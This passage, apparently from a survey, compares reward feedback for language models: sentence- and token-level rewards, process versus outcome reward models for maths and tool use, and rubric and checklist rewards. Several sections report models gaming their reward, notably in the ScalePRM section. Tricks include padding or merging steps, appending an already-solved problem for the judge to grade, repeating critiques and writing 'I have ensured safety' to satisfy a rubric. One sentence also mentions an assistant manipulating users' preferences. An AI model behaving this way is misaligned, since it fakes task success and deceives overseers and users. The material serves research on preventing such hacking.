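Take the answer about gases, with an advantage of −1 and five sentences of equal length. Suppose the false sentence receives 60 per cent of the reward and each true sentence 10 per cent, with $m = 0.5$ and the ratio capped at 2. The tokens of the false sentence then get −1.5 and those of the true ones −0.75. More of the penalty now falls on the false sentence, but training still makes every true sentence less likely. Because shares can't be negative, this method can't reinforce a good sentence in a response that did worse than expected. The shares also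 measure how much the score depends on a sentence, not whether the sentence is good, so an important true sentence could receive much of the penalty.

### How much steadier are sentences?

To test stability, the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with three random seeds. They compared whole-response rewards, rewards divided only among sentences, rewards divided only among tokens, and the full two-stage method. The table shows two of their measures, in thousandths: how much the training objective jumped from one check to the next, and how far the policy drifted from the starting model. Lower values mean steadier training.

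| Division of the reward | Jumps, steps 0–1,000 | Jumps, steps 5,000–6,000 | Drift, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 ± 33.7 | 11.1 ± 25.6 | 5.2 ± 1.4 |
| Sentences only | 1.3 ± 22.0 | 8.7 ± 21.3 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |
| Tokens only | 6.2 ± 23.4 | 9.5 ± 17.0 | 9.0 ± 2.6 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 1.0 ± 13.0 | 7.2 ± 13.6 | 8.4 ± 2.9 |

Early in training, the objective jumped much less with sentence shares than with token shares, but the uncertainties are many times larger than the differences. Late in training, this advantage nearly disappeared. The difference in drift is clearer, at 6.2 for sentences and 9.0 for tokens. However, ordinary whole-response training drifted least late in training, and its reward scores varied least in both periods. The evidence that sentence shares are steadier than token shares is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are steadier than whole-response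 training.

Stress tests with higher learning rates, which make each update larger, gave similar results. Over the first 500 steps, the policy drifted most quickly with token shares and least with ordinary training and sentence shares. At the highest rate, about three times that of the main experiment, two existing token-level methods collapsed, with the training reward falling below zero and staying there for much of the run. One, ABC, divides the reward according to the reward model's attention to each token. The other, SCAR, uses Shapley values, which measure a token's average contribution across different combinations of tokens. The two-stage method didn't collapse. This was a single illustrative run, so it shows that token rewards can fail under aggressive training but doesn't show how often they do.

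Sentence scores did not clearly produce better answers than token scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two-stage method beat the sentences-only version by 54.5 to 35.4 per cent and the tokens-only version by 48.6 to 41.6 per cent, so the tokens-only version did better against it. When a reward model was the judge, the sentences-only version did better. The two-stage method also took 81.5 per cent more time per training step than ordinary RLHF, mostly to score the altered responses.

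### When token scores work

Token scores have done well where the labels are reliable and the reward model is strong. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model whose score for each token estimates the total reward to expect after choosing it. The model is trained to give preferred responses a higher average token score than rejected ones. For maths problems, the preferred responses had the correct final answer and the rejected ones didn't, so there was little disagreement about which was better. The reward model had 70 billion parameters and the policy only 3 billion.

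With PPO, the policy's average accuracy on two sets of maths problems was 52.6 per cent using these token rewards and 46.7 per cent using whole-response rewards. On AlpacaEval, where the labels came from UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rates were much closer, at 26.1 and 24.3 per cent. Maths accuracy and win rates are different scales, but the pattern fits the idea that cleaner labels can support finer scores.

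The way the scores are learned also matters. In the same maths comparison, ABC reached 46.7 per cent, no better than whole-response rewards. Chen and colleagues also found that, in one maths solution, token scores taken from a model trained with DPO gave high rewards to line breaks and overlooked the numbers that made the answer right or wrong. They recommend large models for token-level scoring because it is harder than judging a whole response. On the primary-school problems, the whole-response reward model was better than theirs at picking the correct solution but produced a weaker policy, so accuracy on complete responses is a poor guide to how useful a reward model's finer scores will be.

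Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward modelling changes how the intermediate scores are trained. Besides the usual preference loss, it penalises the squared differences between each token's score and the final score, and between neighbouring scores. These penalties raised accuracy on the first halves of responses from near chance to between 58 and 89 per cent, depending on the model, while accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same. In one example, a model listing Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

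This is good evidence that whole-response labels can train token scores that locate an error, but Nikulkov didn't test using those scores as token rewards. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the policy received only the score at the last token, and the intermediate scores served as the value model's forecasts. The trained policy was no better than one trained with a standard reward model, winning 33.7 per cent of comparisons and losing 34.3, but in one setup the method used 27 per cent less memory and 19 per cent less time per step. Nikulkov suggests that token rewards might be too noisy and that grouping them by sentence or reasoning step could help.

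### Facts the judge never checked

All these methods start from someone's judgement of the whole response. If the judge believes that carbon dioxide is the third most common gas, the preferences will favour answers that name it, and a sentence-level reward model will learn to give the sentence that names it a high score. If the judge doesn't check the gases at all, the preferences contain no information about which one is right. *S2T-RLHF* acknowledges that dividing a reward can't correct a systematic bias in the reward model that produced it.

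The reward model may still penalise some errors that the judge missed. It is built from a language model, which may have already learned about argon, and it can learn from other examples that judges dislike false claims. It might then give the carbon dioxide sentence a low score even if no judge ever penalised it. But that correction depends on what the language model had already learned, and a developer can't tell from the preferences whether the correction is right.

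A comparison on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, gives an idea of how much information direct labels add. Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on labels for final answers, scored 44.9, while a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3. The second model was nine times as large, so labels don't account for the whole gap. Still, 44.9 was the best score among the compared models trained only on final answers, and the gap was widest on the Olympiad-level problems.

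## What has step-by-step feedback achieved in mathematical and tool-use reasoning?

A solution to a maths problem has steps that a judge can assess one at a time and a final answer that a program can check. This has made reasoning the main testing ground for fine and coarse feedback. An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers, and a process reward model learns from labels on steps. Developers use both to select the best of several finished solutions and to supply rewards during training. Process reward models have been fairly successful at selection, but training on their scores has proved much harder.

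### Right answers and sound reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and the primary-school problems of GSM8K, and counted both wrong final answers and solutions that reached the right answer but contained a wrong step.

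One version of the model imitated solutions written by people. Another learned only from final answers. In each of several rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer. The researchers then used two kinds of reward model to choose among each version's solutions.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
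|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

With majority voting, the two versions answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but the one trained on final answers made reasoning errors more often. In one solution, it correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right total for two days. Because the total is correct, feedback on the final answer alone rewards the false statement too.

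The third and fourth rows are the better test of the labels, because imitating a written solution is different from getting feedback on steps. In those rows, the process reward model had only a small advantage. The gap between 4.4 and 3.5 per cent in faulty reasoning means little, because the counts come from 200 solutions per model and the 4.4 could range from 0.6 to 8.3 depending on whether one or both raters had to see an error.

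The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time but matched its training labels, which recorded whether the final answer was right, only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer, but warn that this may not hold outside maths.

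*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. The researchers built reward models from GPT-4 and collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They tested the reward models only on selecting solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent.

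The process and outcome reward models had learned from different solutions. The process model's training data was mostly convincing wrong solutions labelled by people, while the outcome model's was a random sample about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model to label solutions for smaller reward models, an early case of AI feedback on steps. When trained on identical solutions, the smaller models did better with step labels than with whole-solution labels from the same large model, at every amount of data. The step labels stopped at the first wrong step, so for a flawed solution they added only the location of that error. This comparison is unusually direct evidence that locating the error helps a reward model.

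### Labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated the labels automatically instead. They gave a model the solution up to a certain step and had it finish the solution eight times. The step's soft label is the share of these completions that reach the known answer. Its hard label is 1 if any of them reaches it and 0 if none does.

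Suppose four friends buy tickets at £8 each and use a £5 voucher, so that they pay £27.

| Step | Continuations that reach £27 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four tickets cost 4 × 8 = 32." | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "The voucher leaves 32 − 5 = 28." | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| "They pay £28." | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is false, but one continuation redid the subtraction, so the hard label counts the step as correct. The opposite mistake happens on difficult problems, where a true step may be labelled incorrect because the model can't finish the solution. If each continuation from a step has a 10 per cent chance of success, all eight fail with a probability of $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent. The label would then be wrong 43 per cent of the time for a true step and 57 per cent of the time for a false one.

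Even so, the labels were useful. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, in several ways and measured its accuracy.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO, reward after each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

PPO with rewards after each step scored about two points higher than PPO with an outcome reward model. However, both versions used a learned reward model, and the experiment didn't include PPO with a program that checks the answer.

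The other way to replace human labellers is to ask a model whether each step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the methods. The team labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by continuations and once with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. They trained a third reward model on about 264,000 samples from the human-labelled data that Lightman and colleagues had released. The table gives each reward model's score on *ProcessBench*, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, and its average accuracy when picking one of eight solutions.

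| Source of step labels | Olympiad problems: first error found | Olympiad problems: flawless solutions passed | *ProcessBench* average | Correct answer picked from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on continuations rejected almost half of the flawless Olympiad solutions, as one would expect if correct steps on hard problems often fail to lead to a correct answer. The model trained on the AI judge's labels accepted nearly all the flawless solutions but missed more than three-quarters of the errors. The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third as many examples.

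The order is reversed in the last column, where none of the three beats majority voting, which scores 66.2 per cent. Picking one of eight responses tests only the final answer, so a reward model gets no credit for detecting a wrong step behind a right answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that several publicly released process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 per cent of responses. These models were largely scoring the final answer, so success at selection is poor evidence that a reward model checks reasoning.

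Since the two automatic methods make different mistakes, the researchers kept only solutions where both methods located the first error at the same step. About 40 per cent of the solutions remained, and a reward model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the AI judge's labels. The 72-billion-parameter reward model mentioned earlier was built this way. It scored 39.4 points higher on *ProcessBench* than an outcome reward model of the same size, but it was barely better at choosing from eight solutions, scoring 69.3 per cent against 68.9. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement across different models can outperform process reward models at this kind of selection.

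### Why DeepSeek-R1 used final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek whose first version, R1-Zero, was trained without feedback on its individual steps. A program rewarded correct final answers or code that passed its tests, and a second reward enforced the output format. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

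The DeepSeek paper lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and checking whether each one is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds ways to score well without doing the task better, and retraining the reward model to stop this takes substantial resources. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at reranking finished solutions.

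The paper gives no figures for the failed attempts, so its evidence is DeepSeek's experience rather than a controlled comparison. DeepSeek also avoided learned *outcome* reward models on reasoning tasks, again for fear of reward hacking. Much of its objection therefore applies to learned reward models in general, whether they score individual steps or whole answers.

Checking only the answer has drawbacks too. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such training also teaches models to guess an answer and verify it, because an answer found by a lucky search gets the same reward as one that was derived. Nobody has yet tested this with the controlled training experiment that the paper suggests.

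### How models exploit step rewards

Training a model on a judge's scores can teach it to often produce the kinds of solutions that the judge scores wrongly, even if these were rare before training. This risk is smaller when the judge only selects among finished solutions, because they were written without regard to the judge's weaknesses.

*ScalePRM* (2025) records several ways in which models raised their reward without reasoning better. When part of the reward was the share of steps judged correct, models broke simple operations into many small steps. A solution with one wrong step out of four scores 75 per cent, but splitting the three correct steps into twelve raises the score to 92 per cent without fixing the error. When the reward was divided by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. In the worst case, which did not depend on step counts, models appended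 an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the judge graded that one. Training rewards reached their maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

Other papers also report padding. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which trained models added correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote hardly any steps, with no gain in accuracy. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques was rewarded when they resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, which raised that reward while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

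Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, put much of the blame on adding up step rewards. In one of their training examples, three opening steps that only planned the work scored well, and errors came later in the solution. Summed credit made the planning more likely and the erroneous solution steps less likely, which teaches a model to plan and never solve anything. Their alternative is to credit a step with the *lowest* score from that point onward, and to give nothing to steps after the worst one. Here is how the two rules treat four steps, before any baseline:

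| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Sum from here on | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lowest from here on | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

Adding a harmless step at the start, scored 0.9, would raise the first sum to 2.5 but leave the lowest score at −0.7. Using the lowest score suits proofs, which fail if any step fails, better than lists of facts, where the true statements before an error share its penalty.

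With a process reward model trained on human labels, assigning credit by adding up step scores made training collapse almost at once. Using the lowest step score instead matched the results of training on answer checks in about 30 per cent as many updates. Models could still exploit this rule, and some wrote one step or none, which left fewer places for a low score. Answer checks also failed when the checker wrongly accepted long, repetitive responses, which could ruin training within five updates.

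### Progress, reasons and answer checks

Padding a solution can raise the model's reward because a correct step earns a reward even when it achieves nothing. One response is to reward each step for progress, meaning the change it makes in the chance of success. If the model solves the ticket problem from scratch in six of eight attempts, the three steps in the example earn +0.125, −0.75 and −0.125. A sentence that repeats the question leaves the chance unchanged and earns zero. As with the difference rewards described earlier, the total depends only on where the solution starts and ends, so extra steps can't raise it. However, the estimates are noisy. With eight continuations, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 25 points, which would hide most small improvements.

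Labels can also mark useless steps directly. *VersaPRM* (2025) sorts steps into good, OK and bad, and puts correct but redundant steps under OK. A developer can then give these steps a smaller reward than good ones.

A second line of work uses generative judges, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, GenPRM, and extends the idea to questions that require looking up documents, where the judge must check both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it. Written reasons make a judge easier to inspect, but they don't make it safe to train against. The judge in *ScalePRM* that graded the wrong problem was also generative. Format rules, such as allowing only one final answer, stopped the trick.

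Combining step rewards with answer checks has better support. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by adding 10 per cent of answer-based rewards to the step rewards, and it averaged 53.3 per cent on five maths tests. *VeriGate* (2026), in which a verifier gates the step-level supervision, also argues against using a process reward model as the main reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists a method for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, that makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program. If only successful solutions can earn step rewards, a model gains nothing by padding a failed solution, though it might still gain by padding a successful one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that such mixtures are hard to calibrate and that the two signals can conflict.

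### Tool use

An AI agent that uses tools might search the web, pass a figure to a calculator and search again. It is often unclear whether a single action was right, because a failed search can still rule out possibilities. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 485 tool-use tasks with checked final answers and 1,731 human labels on steps. Each step contains a thought, a choice of tool and the tool's input, followed by an observation, the tool's output.

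The researchers then trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model on separate synthetic tasks, with GPT-4o judging and correcting the steps. Each reward model chose among 30 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The process reward model chose a correct attempt 42.65 per cent of the time, compared with 23.89 per cent for the outcome reward model. When Llama was first trained on corrected runs, the process reward model reached 60.25 per cent, about 11 points above the outcome reward model.

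In the second setting, judging the thought, tool and input separately instead of the whole step cut accuracy from 60.25 to 49.48 per cent, roughly the level of the outcome reward model. Nath and colleagues suggest that labels on parts of steps are noisier and constrain the model too much. With whole-step labels, hiding the observations from the reward model lowered accuracy by about five points, so a judge of tool use should see what the tools returned.

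The result depends heavily on how the step scores are combined into one score for the run. Taking the highest step score gave the 60.25 per cent, but the average gave 25.74, the lowest 23.68 and the product 23.06. Under the other three methods, low scores for early mistakes pulled down runs that later recovered. The highest score tended to come from a late step, which is a better sign that the run succeeded, so the process model's advantage may partly come from judging the outcome well. The headline comparison also uses the variant that did best on the test, which inflates the reported advantage. Nath and colleagues tested only selection and left reinforcement learning for later.

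When tools have strict formats, a program can check some steps without a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a check for each operation from that operation's declared input and output types. These checks need no step labels, but they don't measure whether a well-formed search was worth making.

### What carries over to prose

Most prose has no final answer, so a step can't be scored by counting how many continuations from it succeed. Feedback has to come from human labels or an AI judge. Without a final answer, there is also no easy check to limit exploitation, as there was in maths. DeepSeek found that a model could reliably compare short answers with a reference, but that this worked poorly for long-form writing. For general requests, it scored whole responses with learned reward models. It used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its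 final training stage, because longer training risked reward hacking.

Another assumption is that the text divides into meaningful steps, as Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Some documents do, including doctors' notes. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores each statement in a note and picks the best of several drafts. In one flawed draft, an invented treatment received a step score of 0.0067. Scoring individual statements could not show that the plan had left out an MRI scan, so a separate completeness score covered each medical problem. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, also judges both the individual steps and the whole protocol.

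Whole-response feedback suits maths because a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers also encourages sound steps. Uesato and colleagues expect this link to be weaker in other domains. For example, an assistant trained on overall user satisfaction might learn to change what users want so that they are easier to please. Judging each action on its own merits would remove that incentive, because later changes in the user's preferences would not affect the action's reward. This works only if training does not also credit the action with later rewards. Uesato and colleagues' step-based training meets this condition because it treats every step as a separate episode. Ordinary PPO passes later rewards back to earlier actions, which restores the incentive.

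## How can feedback cover qualities that no single sentence shows?

A response can fail even when every sentence in it is acceptable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. Suppose a model states the formula in one sentence, correctly calculates 780 in the next, and stops. Both sentences are true, so a judge that checks them one at a time finds no error, but a doctor who followed the answer could give about five times the recommended initial dose.

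The table shows how a per-sentence judge would treat that answer and three other imaginary ones.

| Fault | Example | What the judge sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted warning | The bicarbonate answer | Two true sentences | The warning that isn't there |
| True sentences that mislead together | "The city installed speed cameras in 2019. Road deaths fell by a third in 2020." Traffic also fell by a third in 2020. | Two accurate facts | The suggestion that the cameras caused the fall |
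| Contradiction | The heroine of a story is an only child in the first paragraph and phones her sister in the sixth | Two sentences that would each suit a story | That one of them has to change |
| Wrong tone | A breezy reply to someone whose father has died | Polite sentences, each perhaps a little too bright | How the reply reads as a whole |

A judge that reads the whole response before marking sentences will notice some of these faults, but it still has to attach each verdict to a sentence. In the story, changing either sentence would fix the fault, so marking the later one is only a convention. In the road example, the best remedy is to keep both sentences and add one about the traffic. Rewarding true sentences doesn't solve the problem of omissions either. If each true sentence earns +1, a warning about overcorrection earns as much as a remark about who devised the formula.

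Whole-response feedback can teach a model to include the warning when some of its responses contain it and others don't. If one of eight sampled answers contains the warning and the judge scores it highest, training makes that whole answer more likely, including the warning. But the judge's score has to reflect the difference, and a request for one overall score doesn't specifically tell it to check for the warning. Developers therefore often score each quality separately instead of each part of the response, as Wu and colleagues did with their separate reward for completeness.

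### Scoring several qualities separately

UltraFeedback, the 2023 collection of AI ratings, was an early large test of this idea. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score. Truthfulness included avoiding self-contradiction, so the ratings covered at least one of the faults above. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score.

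The researchers then trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on the overall score, adding the same human preference data to both. The table shows how often each model agreed with people about which of two responses was better.

| Test set | Average of four scores | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |
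| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Average | 71.0% | 69.9% |

About three-quarters of the gain came from WebGPT, the only one of the four sources that contributed no training data. Separate scores may have given a more precise assessment, but Cui and colleagues point out that GPT-4 also saw all four responses to a prompt together when it scored the separate qualities, and saw each response alone when it gave the overall score. Comparing responses side by side probably makes scores more consistent, and it makes an omission easier to spot. Averaging four scores also cancels some random error, but averaging four overall scores would do the same. We can't tell from this experiment how much each of these effects contributed.

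In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) used preferences from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train a separate preference model for each of a dozen principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness. Together, these models predicted human choices better than one model trained on general principles. A set built on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single model built on Llama-2-7B, which is about twenty times as large. People preferred the Llama model trained with separate scores to the one trained with a single score, though the advantage shrank as model size increased when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

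Williams combined the scores using a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and several other rules, and the differences between the resulting models were indistinguishable from noise. Separate scores also revealed a problem in the human preferences. When Williams fitted the weights to those preferences, the score for avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer can set that weight to zero without collecting new labels.

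But these lists of qualities are the same for every prompt. UltraFeedback's four scores, for example, don't specify that an answer about bicarbonate needs a warning about overcorrection.

### Rubrics written for a single prompt

Since 2025, many projects have had a model write a new rubric for each prompt. For the bicarbonate question, the rubric from Gunjal and colleagues has seven items. The two essential items are using the formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. Three items are important, including an explanation of why the doctor gives only part of the amount at first. One is optional, and the last is a pitfall: failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

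The judge decides whether each item is true of the response, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if item $k$ is true of the response and 0 if it isn't. Items with a negative weight $w_k$ describe faults, so the response earns credit for avoiding them. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they reworded as things to avoid. The weights for this question add up to 5.3. The answer that stops at 780 meets at most the essential item on the formula and the important one on showing the calculation, so its reward is at most 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. All its sentences are true, but it loses reward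 for what it leaves out.

Writing such a list requires knowing what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. The table compares its ratings from 1 to 10 with and without a rubric, and with and without a reference answer.

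| Judge's instructions | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give one score | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Give one score, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The judge saw the reference answer in the first row, but only the model that wrote the rubric saw it in the second. A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and the two together helped most. Rubrics written by doctors reached 34.8 per cent, so AI-written rubrics made with a reference answer were at least as useful.

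The rubrics helped even without a stronger model, o3-mini, to write them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them itself, without reference answers, the trained model still scored 32.7 per cent. Direct scoring evidently left some of the judge's knowledge of good answers unused. HealthBench favours this kind of training, however, because it also grades with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over direct scoring was at most 7 per cent.

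In the best version overall, the judge read the response with the rubric in view and chose one score, instead of using the weighted formula. This lets the judge account for a misleading combination or an odd tone that the rubric's author didn't foresee. In a further test, importance labels made little difference: the score was 37.2 per cent with them and 38.8 without. Restricting the rubric to essential items lowered the score to 34.9. Removing the pitfalls changed nothing, perhaps because it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes another model will make.

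### Checklists from failed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find those mistakes instead of predicting them. Four Qwen models of different sizes answer an instruction, and a 72-billion-parameter model lists the ways their answers could fail. It turns each into a yes-or-no checklist question and rates its importance from 0 to 100. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, a model trained with these checklists satisfied every constraint 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for a model trained with checklists written from the instruction alone.

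The same 72-billion-parameter model gives each item 25 scores from 0 to 100, which the researchers average. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result counts for half of the item's score. The weighted average over all items determines which of two responses is better, and DPO trains on the pair.

Early versions of the trained model could exploit checklists made up only of specific items, and sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a holistic requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum importance. Under this requirement, a response must address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a tone that suits the context.

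The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences the same judge gave without a checklist, and on preferences from Skywork, a leading reward model. InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that a response meets. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1% | 36.2% |
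| Judge, one overall score | 76.1% | 33.4% |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 80.0% | 38.7% |
| Judge, checklist | 84.1% | 37.1% |
| Reward model | 82.0% | 41.5% |

Training on overall scores made the model worse on both tests. In one example that suggests why, the judge compared two translations of a greeting into Spanish and gave 100 to both the correct one and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a two-item checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Checklists had their largest advantage on InFoBench, which is itself a kind of checklist. On AlpacaEval, scoring four fixed qualities worked slightly better than checklists, and the reward model worked much better. Checklists therefore seem most useful when a request has many explicit requirements, and less useful when people mainly care about the general impression. They also take a lot of computation. Judging the training data took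 about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

A model trained on a rubric doesn't learn every item equally well. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual ones remained unmet. Shan and Shao warn that a model may also satisfy the wording of an item without doing what it asks, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" where the rubric asks for a safe answer. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding, but the overviews in the checklist experiment show the same kind of problem in practice.

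### How precise does a rubric need to be?

A checklist can be very fine-grained even if every item concerns the whole response. In their survey of rubric-based training, Shan and Shao suggest that the best level of detail depends on the judge, because small judges need precise criteria and larger ones can work with vaguer wording.

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judge models of every size better at recognising the preferred answer, and that the smallest improved most. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that most other projects treat the judge as a fixed detail. However, judges can disagree about the same rubric.

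The survey bases the claim about larger judges on *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B learns to write both responses and rubrics. A smaller judge, which stays fixed during training, uses a rubric to score the responses. The rubric is rewarded if it leads the judge to score the model's recent responses above its older ones, on the assumption that the model is improving. The method uses no labels from people or stronger models. The table shows the results for judges of different sizes. Judge accuracy is how well the judge, using the learned rubrics, identified preferred responses on a standard test, and the last column is the trained model's average score on twelve benchmarks.

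| Judge's parameters | Judge accuracy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 67.7% |

A more accurate judge did not reliably produce a better model. Li and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that larger judges may cope with vague criteria, so the rubric writer has less reason to be precise. The survey's more general statement goes beyond the evidence. The scores in the last column also show no clear trend, so the 1.7-billion-parameter judge may have come first partly by chance.

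Using more criteria didn't improve results either. When Li and colleagues asked for five to ten criteria, the trained model averaged 67.6 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent for two to five. The instructions for the shorter rubrics also allowed one decisive criterion to carry most of the weight, so the number of criteria may not explain the difference.

The biggest change during training was that the criteria became more specific. Short labels such as "Coherence and flow" made up 21.9 per cent of the untrained model's criteria, but only 0.3 per cent at the end of training. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the learned rubric put 80 per cent of its weight on whether the answer was 144. Even a small judge can check that, but if the rubric writer had worked out the wrong number, the judge would reward the mistake. The pressure to write checkable criteria is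 also a disadvantage for qualities that no single sentence shows. In a writing task with many formal constraints, the learned rubric gave content a low weight, and tone or a misleading implication is at least as hard as content to turn into a simple check.

Even so, rubrics worked better in this experiment than Skywork, a strong conventional reward model. Training on Skywork's scores gave an average of 59.7 per cent across the twelve benchmarks, although Skywork picked preferred responses with 86.4 per cent accuracy, far better than the judge. The full method beat Skywork by nearly ten points, but less than two of those came from learning to write better rubrics, since rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B already gave 67.5 per cent. Many of the benchmarks test maths, code or knowledge, so the average is weak evidence about tone.

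### Keeping the strength of a preference

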